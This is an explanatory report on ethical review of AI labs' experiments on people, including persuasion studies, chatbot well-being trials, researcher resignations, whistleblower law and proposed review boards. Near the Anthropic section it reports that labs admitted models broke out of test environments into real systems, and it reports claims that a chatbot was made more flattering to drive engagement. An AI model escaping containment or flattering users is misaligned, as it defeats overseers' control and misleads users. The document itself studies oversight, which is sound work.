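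These descriptions don't specify how many members are outsiders. If all of them are, the committee is more independent than the Common Rule requires, since the rule calls for only one outside member. If only the chair is an outsider, employees could outvote the chair. Outside academics may also depend on the company for later work or access to its models. McKee recommends paying them because reviewing takes so much time, and payment is not a problem in itself. Who can appoint and dismiss them matters more, and none of these descriptions explains that.

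The company's researchers report the committee's decisions inconsistently. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) reports a "favorable opinion" and gives its number, 24001. The study was a small pilot in which 30 volunteers chatted with a language model and could choose to see replies that a filter would otherwise have hidden as offensive. The committee therefore reviews some small studies as well as large ones. The volunteers were the researchers' colleagues, recruited through internal messaging channels. McKee warns elsewhere that employees may feel pressure to join their own company's research, so it made sense to send this study for review despite its size.

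*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* lists ethics review number 19/002, which covers several studies. In one, researchers told each participant that they were in a group with three other people and an AI assistant, but those three people were apparently not real participants. The committee therefore seems to have accepted some deception well before the manipulation study.

Both protocol numbers look like a year followed by a serial number. If the committee numbers all its protocols this way, a complete list of the numbers would show roughly how many it handles each year without revealing anything confidential about them.

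Akbulut and colleagues write that they conducted the manipulation study under the committee's "supervision", and give no number. Supervision could mean more than approval, such as checks while the experiments were running, or it could just mean approval. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, a study of 880 people, is even vaguer. It mentions the committee's ethical guidelines when explaining why all the participants lived in the UK and spoke fluent English. The committee may well have reviewed the whole study, but a reader can't tell that from a sentence about recruitment.

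The ethics statement for a study designed to manipulate thousands of strangers gives no reference number that readers could quote to the committee, although a pilot with 30 colleagues has one. Three of the researchers on the manipulation study, El-Sayed, Hawkins and Weidinger, had commented on McKee's guidelines, so they presumably knew the advice there to include the number. The company could easily add it.

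It would be more useful to know what happens when Google DeepMind's committee objects. Research ethics committees in Britain's health service also give a "favourable opinion", and a study there cannot start without one. But at the University of Zurich, the committee that assessed the Reddit experiment could only advise, and the researchers ignored part of its advice. DeepMind's committee might resemble either. The best evidence would be the number of studies it had refused or sent back for changes. Research papers are unlikely to include that number, because researchers usually write papers about studies that went ahead.

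McKee also lists Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, founded in 2019, among several ethics bodies that organisations have set up outside the American system of review boards. It appears to be separate from the committee that reviews experiments on people. Such a committee might be the right body to decide what happens to a persuasive model after a study ends, but McKee does not describe its powers.

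### OpenAI, MIT and a commercial board

OpenAI used an outside review board, WCG, for its 2025 trial of how chatbots affect people's well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained WCG's approval, number 20243987.

Nobody instructed the chatbot to change people's minds, so this was not a persuasion experiment. But participants could have become attached to the chatbot, which a debriefing may not undo, and the researchers had made one version more emotionally engaging than usual. A reviewer would therefore have had to consider some of the same harms as in a long manipulation study.

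Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral, professional voice, or an engaging, more expressive voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal subjects, such as what they were most grateful for, impersonal subjects, or anything they liked. Every week, participants answered questions about their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and whether they used it compulsively.

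On average, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also spent less time with others. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the time of year caused both changes. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not control how long people chatted beyond the daily minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more.

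For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. The engaging voice was not the most harmful version, but a board could not have known that in advance. It would have had to treat that voice as a possible cause of dependence and ask how the researchers would notice if someone was getting into difficulty.

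Fang and colleagues disclose enough about how they protected participants that an outsider can judge many of the protections without seeing the review board's file. They gave participants information about mental health support in the consent form and at the end of every survey. They monitored daily use of the chatbot throughout the study and found nobody using it to an extreme degree. Participants explicitly agreed to let the researchers analyse their conversations, and before passing the data to MIT, OpenAI removed personal details that people had unintentionally revealed. The researchers also publicly registered their questions and hypotheses.

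A reviewer might still question the pay. Participants earned $100 for completing the full study, but only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled did so. Some left, and the researchers excluded others, for example for missing the daily task three days in a row. A reviewer would ask what the other 1,558 people received, because a payment that depends on finishing can keep people in a study they would rather leave. Anyone who left because the chatbot made them feel worse would also be missing from the results.

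Readers can tell from the published approval that a board outside OpenAI accepted the study, but not what the board asked the researchers to change or how closely it looked. WCG's reviewers don't work for OpenAI, so they have less reason than OpenAI employees would to worry about delaying a product. But a commercial board needs clients, and it might lose some if it became known for refusing studies. Outsiders can't tell from the approval number whether that pressure had any effect.

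MIT's involvement makes the approval harder to interpret as evidence about OpenAI. Universities often require review regardless of who funds a study, so MIT may have needed an approval that OpenAI would not have sought for its own project. The trial shows that OpenAI is willing to use an outside board when it works with a university. The WCG number applies only to this well-being trial, which is not evidence either way about the company's persuasion tests, such as ChangeMyView, in which people grade a model's arguments.

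### Three million ordinary conversations

The trial was one half of a larger project. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, also studied ordinary use of the product. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem and dependence. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. A pop-up survey on the ChatGPT website drew 4,076 responses.

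No human read the conversations in the main analysis, and the system kept only the classifiers' labels. In their summary of the project, Phang and colleagues call the trial board-approved and the analysis of conversations "privacy-preserving". The analysis may still have been reviewed, but a privacy safeguard does not replace an ethics review. Even if no employee can read a conversation, a reviewer should ask who may use a label that marks someone as lonely or dependent, and for how long.

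These labels could help OpenAI protect people, for example by offering a break to someone who talks to the chatbot all night. The company could also use them to find customers who would be unlikely to cancel a subscription. Nothing in Phang and colleagues' account suggests that it did this, but a reviewer would want this kind of later use ruled out in writing.

The Common Rule might not have required a full review even if it had applied. Voluntary surveys often qualify for an exemption, and the rule does not cover old chat logs if the researchers cannot readily tell who wrote them. But OpenAI linked the labels and survey answers to internal user identifiers to follow the same people over time. Someone at the company could presumably match an identifier to an account, which makes it harder to argue that the users were anonymous.

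The analysis also differed from a persuasion experiment because the researchers observed these users without trying to change them. Phang and colleagues give ethics as one reason for not experimenting on the platform itself. They believe that users "should be informed of and opt in to any experiments" on emotional well-being, particularly when researchers are looking for psychological harm. OpenAI employees published this standard under their own names. It is much stricter than the one used by Facebook's researchers, who relied on users' acceptance of the terms of service for an experiment on emotions.

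### A public institute's reviews

The UK AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it runs persuasion experiments much like those of the labs but has no product to sell. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the institute's Research Assurance Board approved their experiments on petitions and donations. The researchers obtained informed consent, debriefed all participants, and paid them about £12 an hour. They did not store the names and email addresses that participants gave to the petition websites.

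The ethics statement doesn't give a reference number or describe the board's members, so the government institute disclosed less on these points than OpenAI and MIT did. The board belongs to the same organisation as several of the researchers, which makes it formally no more independent than a company's internal committee, although its members don't have to consider a share price.

For the institute's earlier study of 76,977 British adults, the researchers named committees at Oxford and MIT as well as the Research Assurance Board. For the petition study, they name only the board, even though some of them also work at Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The paper doesn't make clear whether the universities relied on the board's decision or their committees also reviewed the study. This matters because a university committee would have been the only reviewer from outside the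 institute.

*RealityTest* (2026), another of the institute's studies, examined how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. The paper reports approval from an internal committee that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up specifically to review research on people. The committee considered data protection as well as ethics, including whether the study needed a formal assessment of its privacy risks. This committee may be the Research Assurance Board under another name, or a separate body.

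*RealityTest* also includes the consent text that participants saw. In it, the researchers promised partial payment to people who withdrew, in proportion to the questions they had answered, said how long they would keep the data, and named someone to contact with concerns. This text is more useful to an outsider than the word "approved", because a reader can compare the promises with what happened in the study, and another lab can copy them.

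The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, so a committee in its former department may no longer be responsible for its research. The institute would help outsiders by explaining which body now reviews its experiments and whether its own managers can overrule that body.

One advantage of a public institute is that anyone can ask a British government department for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. A member of the public could therefore request the board's decisions on persuasion studies, although exemptions, including one for national security, might cover some of them. Nobody has the same right to records from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The closest American equivalent for private research is Maryland's rule that anyone may request a review board's minutes.

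### Committees that call themselves equivalent

Some researchers describe an internal committee as equivalent to an institutional review board (IRB). *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), a study of AI assistants that people wear, reports approval from the researchers' institute's Research Review Committee, which it describes as "IRB equivalent". The committee checked the study against standards for health and safety, ethics, law and privacy.

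The participants seem to have been well protected. They earned $50 an hour, received a detailed document explaining the study's potential risks, and could ask a coordinator questions before signing it. A company that recruited them used wording approved in advance. A review board would look for these measures.

But "equivalent" is the researchers' own word, and no federal regulator has to confirm it for privately funded research in the United States. The statement leaves out who sits on the committee and whether any members come from outside the company. Combining ethics with legal review also gives a committee two jobs that can conflict. For example, an honest debriefing might be right for participants but expose the company to complaints, and the committee would have to decide which matters more.

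An internal committee could also do better than a conventional board. McKee notes that many critics find American boards too bureaucratic and more concerned with procedure than ethics. People who work with language models every day would be more likely to ask for a chatbot's hidden instructions, or to notice that a model update halfway through a study had changed the treatment. McKee cites Microsoft Research's Ethics Review Program, started in 2013, as an early example of a body outside the usual system, but does not assess its independence or its power to refuse a study. Facebook's later review group, made up of employees, required unanimous agreement but kept its members' names secret, so outsiders could not judge its independence.

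### How often do AI papers mention a review?

Ethics statements were rare in AI research until recently. McKee used a language model to read every paper from two major AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). About 9% of the papers involved collecting original data from people. The table shows how many of those papers reported each of three ethical practices.

| Practice reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both, weighted average |
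|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Informed consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Pay | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

McKee calls the count exploratory. The language model may have misread some papers, and the results cover everyone who published at these conferences, not only companies. They also predate the large experiments on persuasive chatbots, so they are better evidence of AI researchers' earlier habits than of what the leading labs do now.

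The figures measure what papers report, which can differ greatly from what researchers did. Only 2.6% of the AAAI studies reported obtaining consent, but many other researchers probably obtained some form of it and didn't think it worth mentioning, since people who take paid tasks online normally agree to something before they start. That agreement may have fallen well short of informed consent, but the figures don't measure how often.

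Some of the gap between the two conferences may come from their submission procedures. NeurIPS asks authors about ethics approval, which might lead researchers to mention an approval they already had or to seek one before their next study. Differences in the kinds of research at each conference could also contribute. Even at NeurIPS, almost half of the papers with human participants did not report a review.

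By this standard, the recent persuasion studies from Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute do well, because they name a reviewing body. But naming a body was a low standard even in 2021, at least in psychology, where McKee describes open reporting of ethical practices as normal. It's also less informative when the body is inside the organisation that ran the study. A reader can look up the rules and membership requirements of a well-known university's board, but the name of a company committee means little without an account of how it works.

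### The tests that nobody publishes

All of these disclosures concern published studies. Companies also run A/B tests on ordinary users, and most of these never lead to a paper. Without a paper, there is nowhere to put an ethics statement, so the lack of one doesn't show whether the test was reviewed.

The principle that Phang and colleagues proposed would cover some of these tests. A company would have to ask its users before testing whether a warmer chatbot made lonely people more dependent on it. But Phang and colleagues present this as their own belief, not as a rule that OpenAI enforces on its product teams. The principle is also limited to emotional well-being, so it would not obviously apply to a test of which message persuades the most people to keep paying, or of whether a chatbot can change users' opinions on tax.

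It is also hard to decide which product tests concern well-being. In OpenAI's survey, both heavy users of voice mode and a random sample of other voice users seemed sensitive to changes in the chatbot's voice or personality, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress about them. If the company gave half its users a new personality to see whether they returned more often, the product team would probably call it a test of engagement. But a user who relied on the old personality might feel she had lost a companion, and by the researchers' own principle, someone should have asked her permission first.

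Participants can't always supply the missing information by describing what happened to them. McKee points out that companies studying advanced language models may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements first. Even an agreement that allows people to report harm may deter them from doing so, because the legal language is hard to understand and they may fear losing their pay or being sued. Users in an A/B test haven't signed such an agreement, but most don't know they have anything to report.

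Comparing labs by their published papers can also favour the most secretive companies. Google DeepMind released enough detail about its manipulation study for critics to notice a missing protocol number and question the bonus payments. A lab that ran the same experiment and published only a score, or nothing at all, would have given them much less to criticise. Often only that lab's employees would know how carefully it had reviewed the experiment, or whether it had reviewed it at all.

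## What does a researcher's departure tell outsiders?

A lab's employees are often the only people who know how it reviews its experiments, so outsiders pay attention when one quits and criticises the company. Several researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have done this since 2025. Their departures are hard to interpret because people also leave companies that behave well.

### Leaving and speaking up

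In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Exit is harder to ignore than voice, but it provides little information, since a firm that loses customers has to guess at the reasons a complaint would have given.

Suppose a researcher thinks the chatbot in the school-week study should not use guilt. If she objects at a meeting, her colleagues learn exactly what she minds and may change the script, but nobody outside hears about it. If she quits without comment, outsiders can see that she has left but not why. They learn what she objected to only if she leaves and explains her reasons in public.

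Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the lab may lose the one person who would have objected to the next script. Loyalty keeps such people inside and arguing for longer, but Hirschman distrusted it in some cases. Officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in the US government partly because they thought policy would be worse without them, and that reason for staying gets stronger as policy gets worse. A researcher at a careless lab could reason the same way, so a researcher's long service is not evidence that the lab is careful.

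### A worked example with invented figures

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence arrives. If B means that a lab reviews its persuasion experiments badly, and R means that a particular researcher resigns, the rule is:

P(B given R) = P(R given B) × P(B) ÷ [P(R given B) × P(B) + P(R given not B) × P(not B)]

The figures in this example are invented. An outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab's review is bad. The researcher has a 30% chance of leaving within a year if the review is bad and a 15% chance if it is good, because people also leave for better pay or a shorter commute. When she leaves within the year, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the review is bad rises to (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 33%.

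If she had been equally likely to leave in both cases, the probability would have stayed at 20%, however dramatic her exit. Starting from 20%, the new probability depends only on the ratio between the two chances, called the likelihood ratio. The table applies the same calculation to other things the outsider might learn.

| What the outsider learns | Chance if review is bad | Chance if review is good | Probability of bad review afterwards |
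|---|---|---|---|
| This researcher left | 30% | 15% | 33% |
| She left and publicly blamed the review | 5% | 0.5% | 71% |
| At least one of 20 such researchers left | 99.9% | 96% | 21% |
| She stayed | 70% | 85% | 17% |

The third row assumes that the 20 people decide independently. Somebody nearly always leaves a team of that size within a year, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the news that "another researcher has quit". A public complaint about the review is much stronger evidence of a problem, because people at a well-run lab would rarely make one.

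A researcher's resignation is evidence about a company's review of experiments only if the complaint is relevant to that review. A resignation over advertising may be good evidence about the company's advertising, but it is no evidence about the review if people would be just as likely to resign over adverts whether the review was good or bad.

### Publishing and advertising at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on WIRED's reporting, his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. The message reached the public through unnamed sources.

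Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work. Neither reply contradicts Cunningham outright. A research team can grow while its unwelcome findings become harder to publish. A company that feels responsible for the effects of its findings also has a reason to release them selectively.

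Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a milder complaint about publishing when he left in October 2024. Boards accept deception in persuasion experiments partly because the knowledge is valuable, so if a lab can shelve an awkward result, participants may have put up with the deception for very little. Cunningham's departure is a reason to ask who controls the publication of persuasion results, but he worked on economics, so it is not evidence that anyone has buried one.

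Zoë Hitzig's complaint was more directly about manipulation. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT, after working for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she accepted that adverts can help pay for an expensive service. But she objected that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". She warned that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent" (quoted in ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*).

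Most of this is a forecast. Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's principles and later ones to break them, because the revenue would create "strong incentives to override its own rules". When the test began, OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it later repeated that the answers remained independent and unbiased. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended adverts as a way to serve people who can't afford a subscription. These replies concern the company's present policy, so they don't address Hitzig's prediction that the company will later break it.

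According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig made one claim about the present, that OpenAI was already optimising for engagement and making the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. Outsiders could partly check this by comparing successive versions of the model. A company that optimises for engagement probably also runs A/B tests to see what keeps people talking, and such tests seldom lead to a paper. That OpenAI runs them is an inference, though, because Hitzig objected to an incentive and did not report an experiment.

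### Two warnings from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left on the same day as Hitzig. His letter to colleagues, reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, is much vaguer. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen in himself, the company and society "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also thanked his colleagues warmly, said he had achieved what he wanted there, and hoped to study poetry.

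A researcher who had watched his company break its promises could have written this letter, and so could one who was tired and wanted a different life. In the terms of the worked example, its likelihood ratio is hard to distinguish from 1. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work and pointed out that he was not the head of safety or in charge of the company's broader safeguards. This corrects an exaggerated idea of his job but doesn't explain what the pressures were.

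The most informative part of the letter is a footnote. In it, Sharma says he described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them on transparency and accountability inside the company, and that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. So he had raised his concerns internally before leaving, and somebody at Anthropic has his specific complaints. He lists his last project there, on how AI assistants could "distort our humanity", among the work he is proudest of, though its closeness to manipulation could invite speculation that it led to his departure.

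Jacob Coxon was far more direct when he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

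Coxon is the only one of the four known to have given up equity. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six before they own their shares, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI too, so it is hard to see his post as an attempt to profit from that stake. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he was right or that he knew about work he never saw.

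In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". So by his own account, his departure is not evidence that Anthropic had already skipped any.

Outsiders learned more from the replies of people who stayed than from the resignation itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI pursue the aims its makers intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His percentage is a personal guess, but as a senior employee he is well placed to know whether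 the company has a plan.

Anthropic's official reply was that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei had just published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and Coxon called it "a substantial step" in a television interview, according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). But the essay ruled out halting training, whereas Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models. OpenAI declined to comment, though its chief scientist called for extreme caution.

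Sceptics suspected a publicity campaign because the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. As paddo argues, most people who leave with a message arrange some press coverage, and this has no bearing on what his former colleagues confirmed. The size of his audience doesn't show how strong the evidence is either. The first post had 169 million views within five days, and The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with reviving a bipartisan push for a federal AI safety law. Coxon's subject was human extinction, and he said nothing about how either company treats its study participants.

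None of the four blamed a persuasion experiment, and no prominent departure from an AI lab appears to have been publicly tied to one. This is only slightly reassuring, because people who object to an experiment have several reasons to keep quiet.

### Why silence is weak evidence

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Some of these agreements also forbade people to mention that they existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. That threat was harsher than the one Coxon faced, since he gave up shares he had not yet earned. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and gave the details to Vox journalist Kelsey Piper. Kokotajlo estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's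 wealth.

After Piper's report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out, because they had to decide whether to speak before they knew whether the company would act on it.

In the invented example, each researcher had a 5% chance of leaving with a public complaint if the review was bad and a 0.5% chance if it was good. If nobody on a team of 20 complained in a year, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the review was bad would fall from 20% to 9%. Now suppose such an agreement silences nine in ten would-be critics, at good and bad labs alike. The same silence would then lower the estimate only to 19%. A complaint that still gets out would be just as informative as before, because it would still be ten times as likely under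 bad review as under good.

Agreements that restrict what employees can say distort the evidence most when nothing seems to be wrong. Hearing no complaints should give outsiders little reassurance if they don't know what the employees have signed.

Confidentiality agreements let people criticise their old employer but not reveal what they learned there, so a former employee can say that he is worried but not why. Sharma's footnote suggests that this caused some of the vagueness in his letter. A lab has a legitimate need to keep its code and its participants' conversations confidential. But it could let former employees disclose whether a board had reviewed a study and what the board decided, without giving away anything a competitor could use.

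Ordinary equity also keeps people quiet. CNN noted in February 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. An employee who expects to be able to sell shares soon has a strong reason to wait, and a former employee who still holds shares has some reason not to damage their value.

Some departures involve disputed facts. Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the company's plan to allow pornographic content in ChatGPT, and OpenAI then fired her, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that CNN summarises. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to anything she had raised at work. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders without access to the personnel file can't tell which account is true. Whatever the real reason was, her colleagues may have concluded that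 objecting would put their jobs at risk.

Staying at a lab also doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher approves. In 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. Many probably were content. But Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton all stayed at Anthropic while publicly agreeing with Coxon, whose account Marks and Benton called "broadly accurate". If they had said nothing, outsiders might have assumed that all three were satisfied.

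### Would the law protect a complaint about an experiment?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

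A private lab in the United States can usually run a persuasion study without ethical review and not break any federal rule on research, so an employee who reports such a study may not be reporting a violation.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency or to someone at the company with the power to investigate. If the researcher on the school study reported only that the chatbot had used guilt and that no board had reviewed the script, she would have a weak claim to protection. Her claim would be stronger if the lab had publicly promised independent review and skipped it, since the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deceptive. If the lab had recruited participants in Maryland, where state law extends the federal research rules to private studies, she might also have a violation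 to report.

In 2026, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, added protection mainly for AI employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. A psychologist who runs persuasion tests may not belong to the protected group, and a participant's distress falls far short of a catastrophic risk. The law would be more useful to her if the lab's safety framework promised ethical review, though the law may not cover such a promise.

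Federal protection depends on what else the study involves. Federal law protects employees of organisations with federal grants or contracts who report violations connected with that money, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. It also protects people who report securities violations to the US financial regulator, and companies may not use agreements to stop them. That might help if a lab had misled investors about how it reviews its research, but it would protect participants only indirectly.

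British law is a better fit, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It protects workers who report a danger to "the health or safety of any individual" if they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. An agreement can't take this protection away. A researcher would have a strong case if they reported that a companion chatbot was making participants ill, but not if they merely found a script about school hours unpleasant. European Union law protects workers who report breaches of data-protection and consumer law, which could cover a lab that unlawfully collected people's political opinions during a study.

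Most of these whistleblower laws protect people who report to an employer or a regulator, and offer much less to someone who publishes a newspaper essay or a thread on X. A researcher who wants legal protection is therefore usually better off making a complaint that outsiders will not hear about. She also needs to find an official with the power to act on it, which may be hard if the lab funded its own study.

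## What forms of oversight have been proposed, and what would each fix?

An employee who objects to a persuasion experiment needs to be able to complain to someone who can stop it. Lawyers, legislators and researchers have suggested several ways to create such a role or body at private companies. The proposals differ mainly in who chooses the reviewers and which studies they must review.

### A committee inside the company

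A company could set up its own review committee made up mostly of outsiders. Its researchers would submit every study on people, along with any hidden instructions for the chatbot, and could not start without the committee's approval. Google DeepMind already has a committee chaired by outside academics. The power to refuse matters because the University of Zurich's committee could only advise, and it did not stop the Reddit experiment.

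An independent review committee would probably have stopped OkCupid's test of false match scores. Members with no stake in whether the algorithm worked would have been more likely to ask what happened to users who chose a date because of a false score.

The weakness is that the company chooses the outside members, pays them and decides what they see. Fixed terms would give them some security, because the company could not dismiss them for refusing a popular project. They should also be able to see the company's full list of running experiments and select any of them for review. A company that runs many A/B tests needs such a list anyway, to stop the tests from interfering with one another.

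### Paying an outside board

A company can also send its protocol to a commercial review board. Much American medical research already works this way. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, commercial boards reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021.

Facebook could have hired a review board to assess its experiment on emotions. Unlike Cornell's board, that board could not have treated the study as another institution's responsibility.

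But a board that depends on fees has a reason to please its clients. In 2009, GAO investigators approached three commercial boards with a study of a fictitious medical device, and one board, which later closed, approved it. The investigators also registered a fake board with the US health department. Senator Warren's office (2023) argued that private equity firms had since made conflicts of interest worse by taking over review boards.

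A commercial board with hundreds of clients may be freer to refuse a study than an employee judging a colleague's project, because the board can afford to lose a client. A bigger danger is that a company will take a refused study to a more lenient board, so companies should have to disclose earlier refusals. Government inspections would help less. The Food and Drug Administration plans to inspect busy commercial boards at least once every five years, but its inspections cover only research on the products it regulates.

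### Consumer subject review boards

*Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013) suggests a form of review for companies that experiment on consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department or industry itself would commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, modelled on the Belmont Report. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees from different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as Calo's example of a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through adverts before demanding a refund. Calo, a law professor, preferred this to copying university boards because companies have to work quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors.

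This arrangement would cover product tests that nobody plans to publish. Asking who benefits is also a good way to sort chatbot experiments. A test of whether a calmer voice helps people sleep would pass quickly, unlike a test of which plea stops them from cancelling a subscription.

The difficulty is that the reviewers' salaries depend on the company's success, as they did in Facebook's later review group. Calo admits that companies would find ways to game the system, but expects that just making them think systematically about ethics would bring some improvement. A board that was robust and transparent enough might also earn the company a safe harbour, meaning protection from some FTC enforcement. This protection would be justified only if the FTC checked how the board worked. Otherwise, a company could gain it by setting up a committee that approved everything.

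The idea attracted more interest after the Facebook controversy. *Beyond the Common Rule*, a paper from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum on ethical review outside universities, develops it.

### The DETOUR Act

In July 2023, four US senators from both parties introduced the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act), which would have made consent and review compulsory for some company experiments. The bill applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period. These companies would have needed express agreement from each user before placing them in a group for behavioural research designed to alter their emotions. Accepting the terms of service would not have counted as agreement. Nobody under 17 could have given valid consent, so companies could not have included them in these experiments.

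The company would also have needed a review board with the power to reject or change a study. It would have had to register the board with the FTC and disclose its members' names, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would have written rules to protect the board from the company's influence. Every 90 days, the company would have had to tell affected users the general purpose of the research, and tell the public about any such research meant to increase engagement or sales.

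Facebook's study would have broken these rules because the company relied on its terms of service for consent. The rules would not have covered OkCupid because it had far fewer users.

The bill's main weakness is its definition of research. A chatbot that changes people's minds about the minimum wage by giving them facts does not obviously alter their emotions, so most of AI labs' published persuasion experiments would fall outside the definition. A better amendment would add only tests that use deception, guilt or other manipulative tactics, because adding beliefs and purchases to the definition would make the bill cover almost every test of an advert.

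Meyer's defence of corporate experiments suggests another objection to the bill, which would require a company to get consent to try an upsetting design on half its users but not to impose it on all of them. The bill would ban some designs whether or not anyone tests them, including those that impair users' choices in order to get their data and those that encourage compulsive use by children. It would not ban a chatbot that manipulates adults into buying something.

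The bill never became law. ProPublica's *DETOUR Act* lists its last major action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and *DETOUR Act*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, marks it as defunct. Senator Mark Warner had already introduced bills against manipulative design in 2019 and 2021, according to The Record's *Senators take another shot at cracking down on ‘dark patterns’*. The sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced the 2023 bill. The committee has since turned to other legislation. McKinney (2026), in *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote*, criticised four internet bills due for a committee vote that August, including the CHATBOT Act.

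### Lessons from trials that infect volunteers

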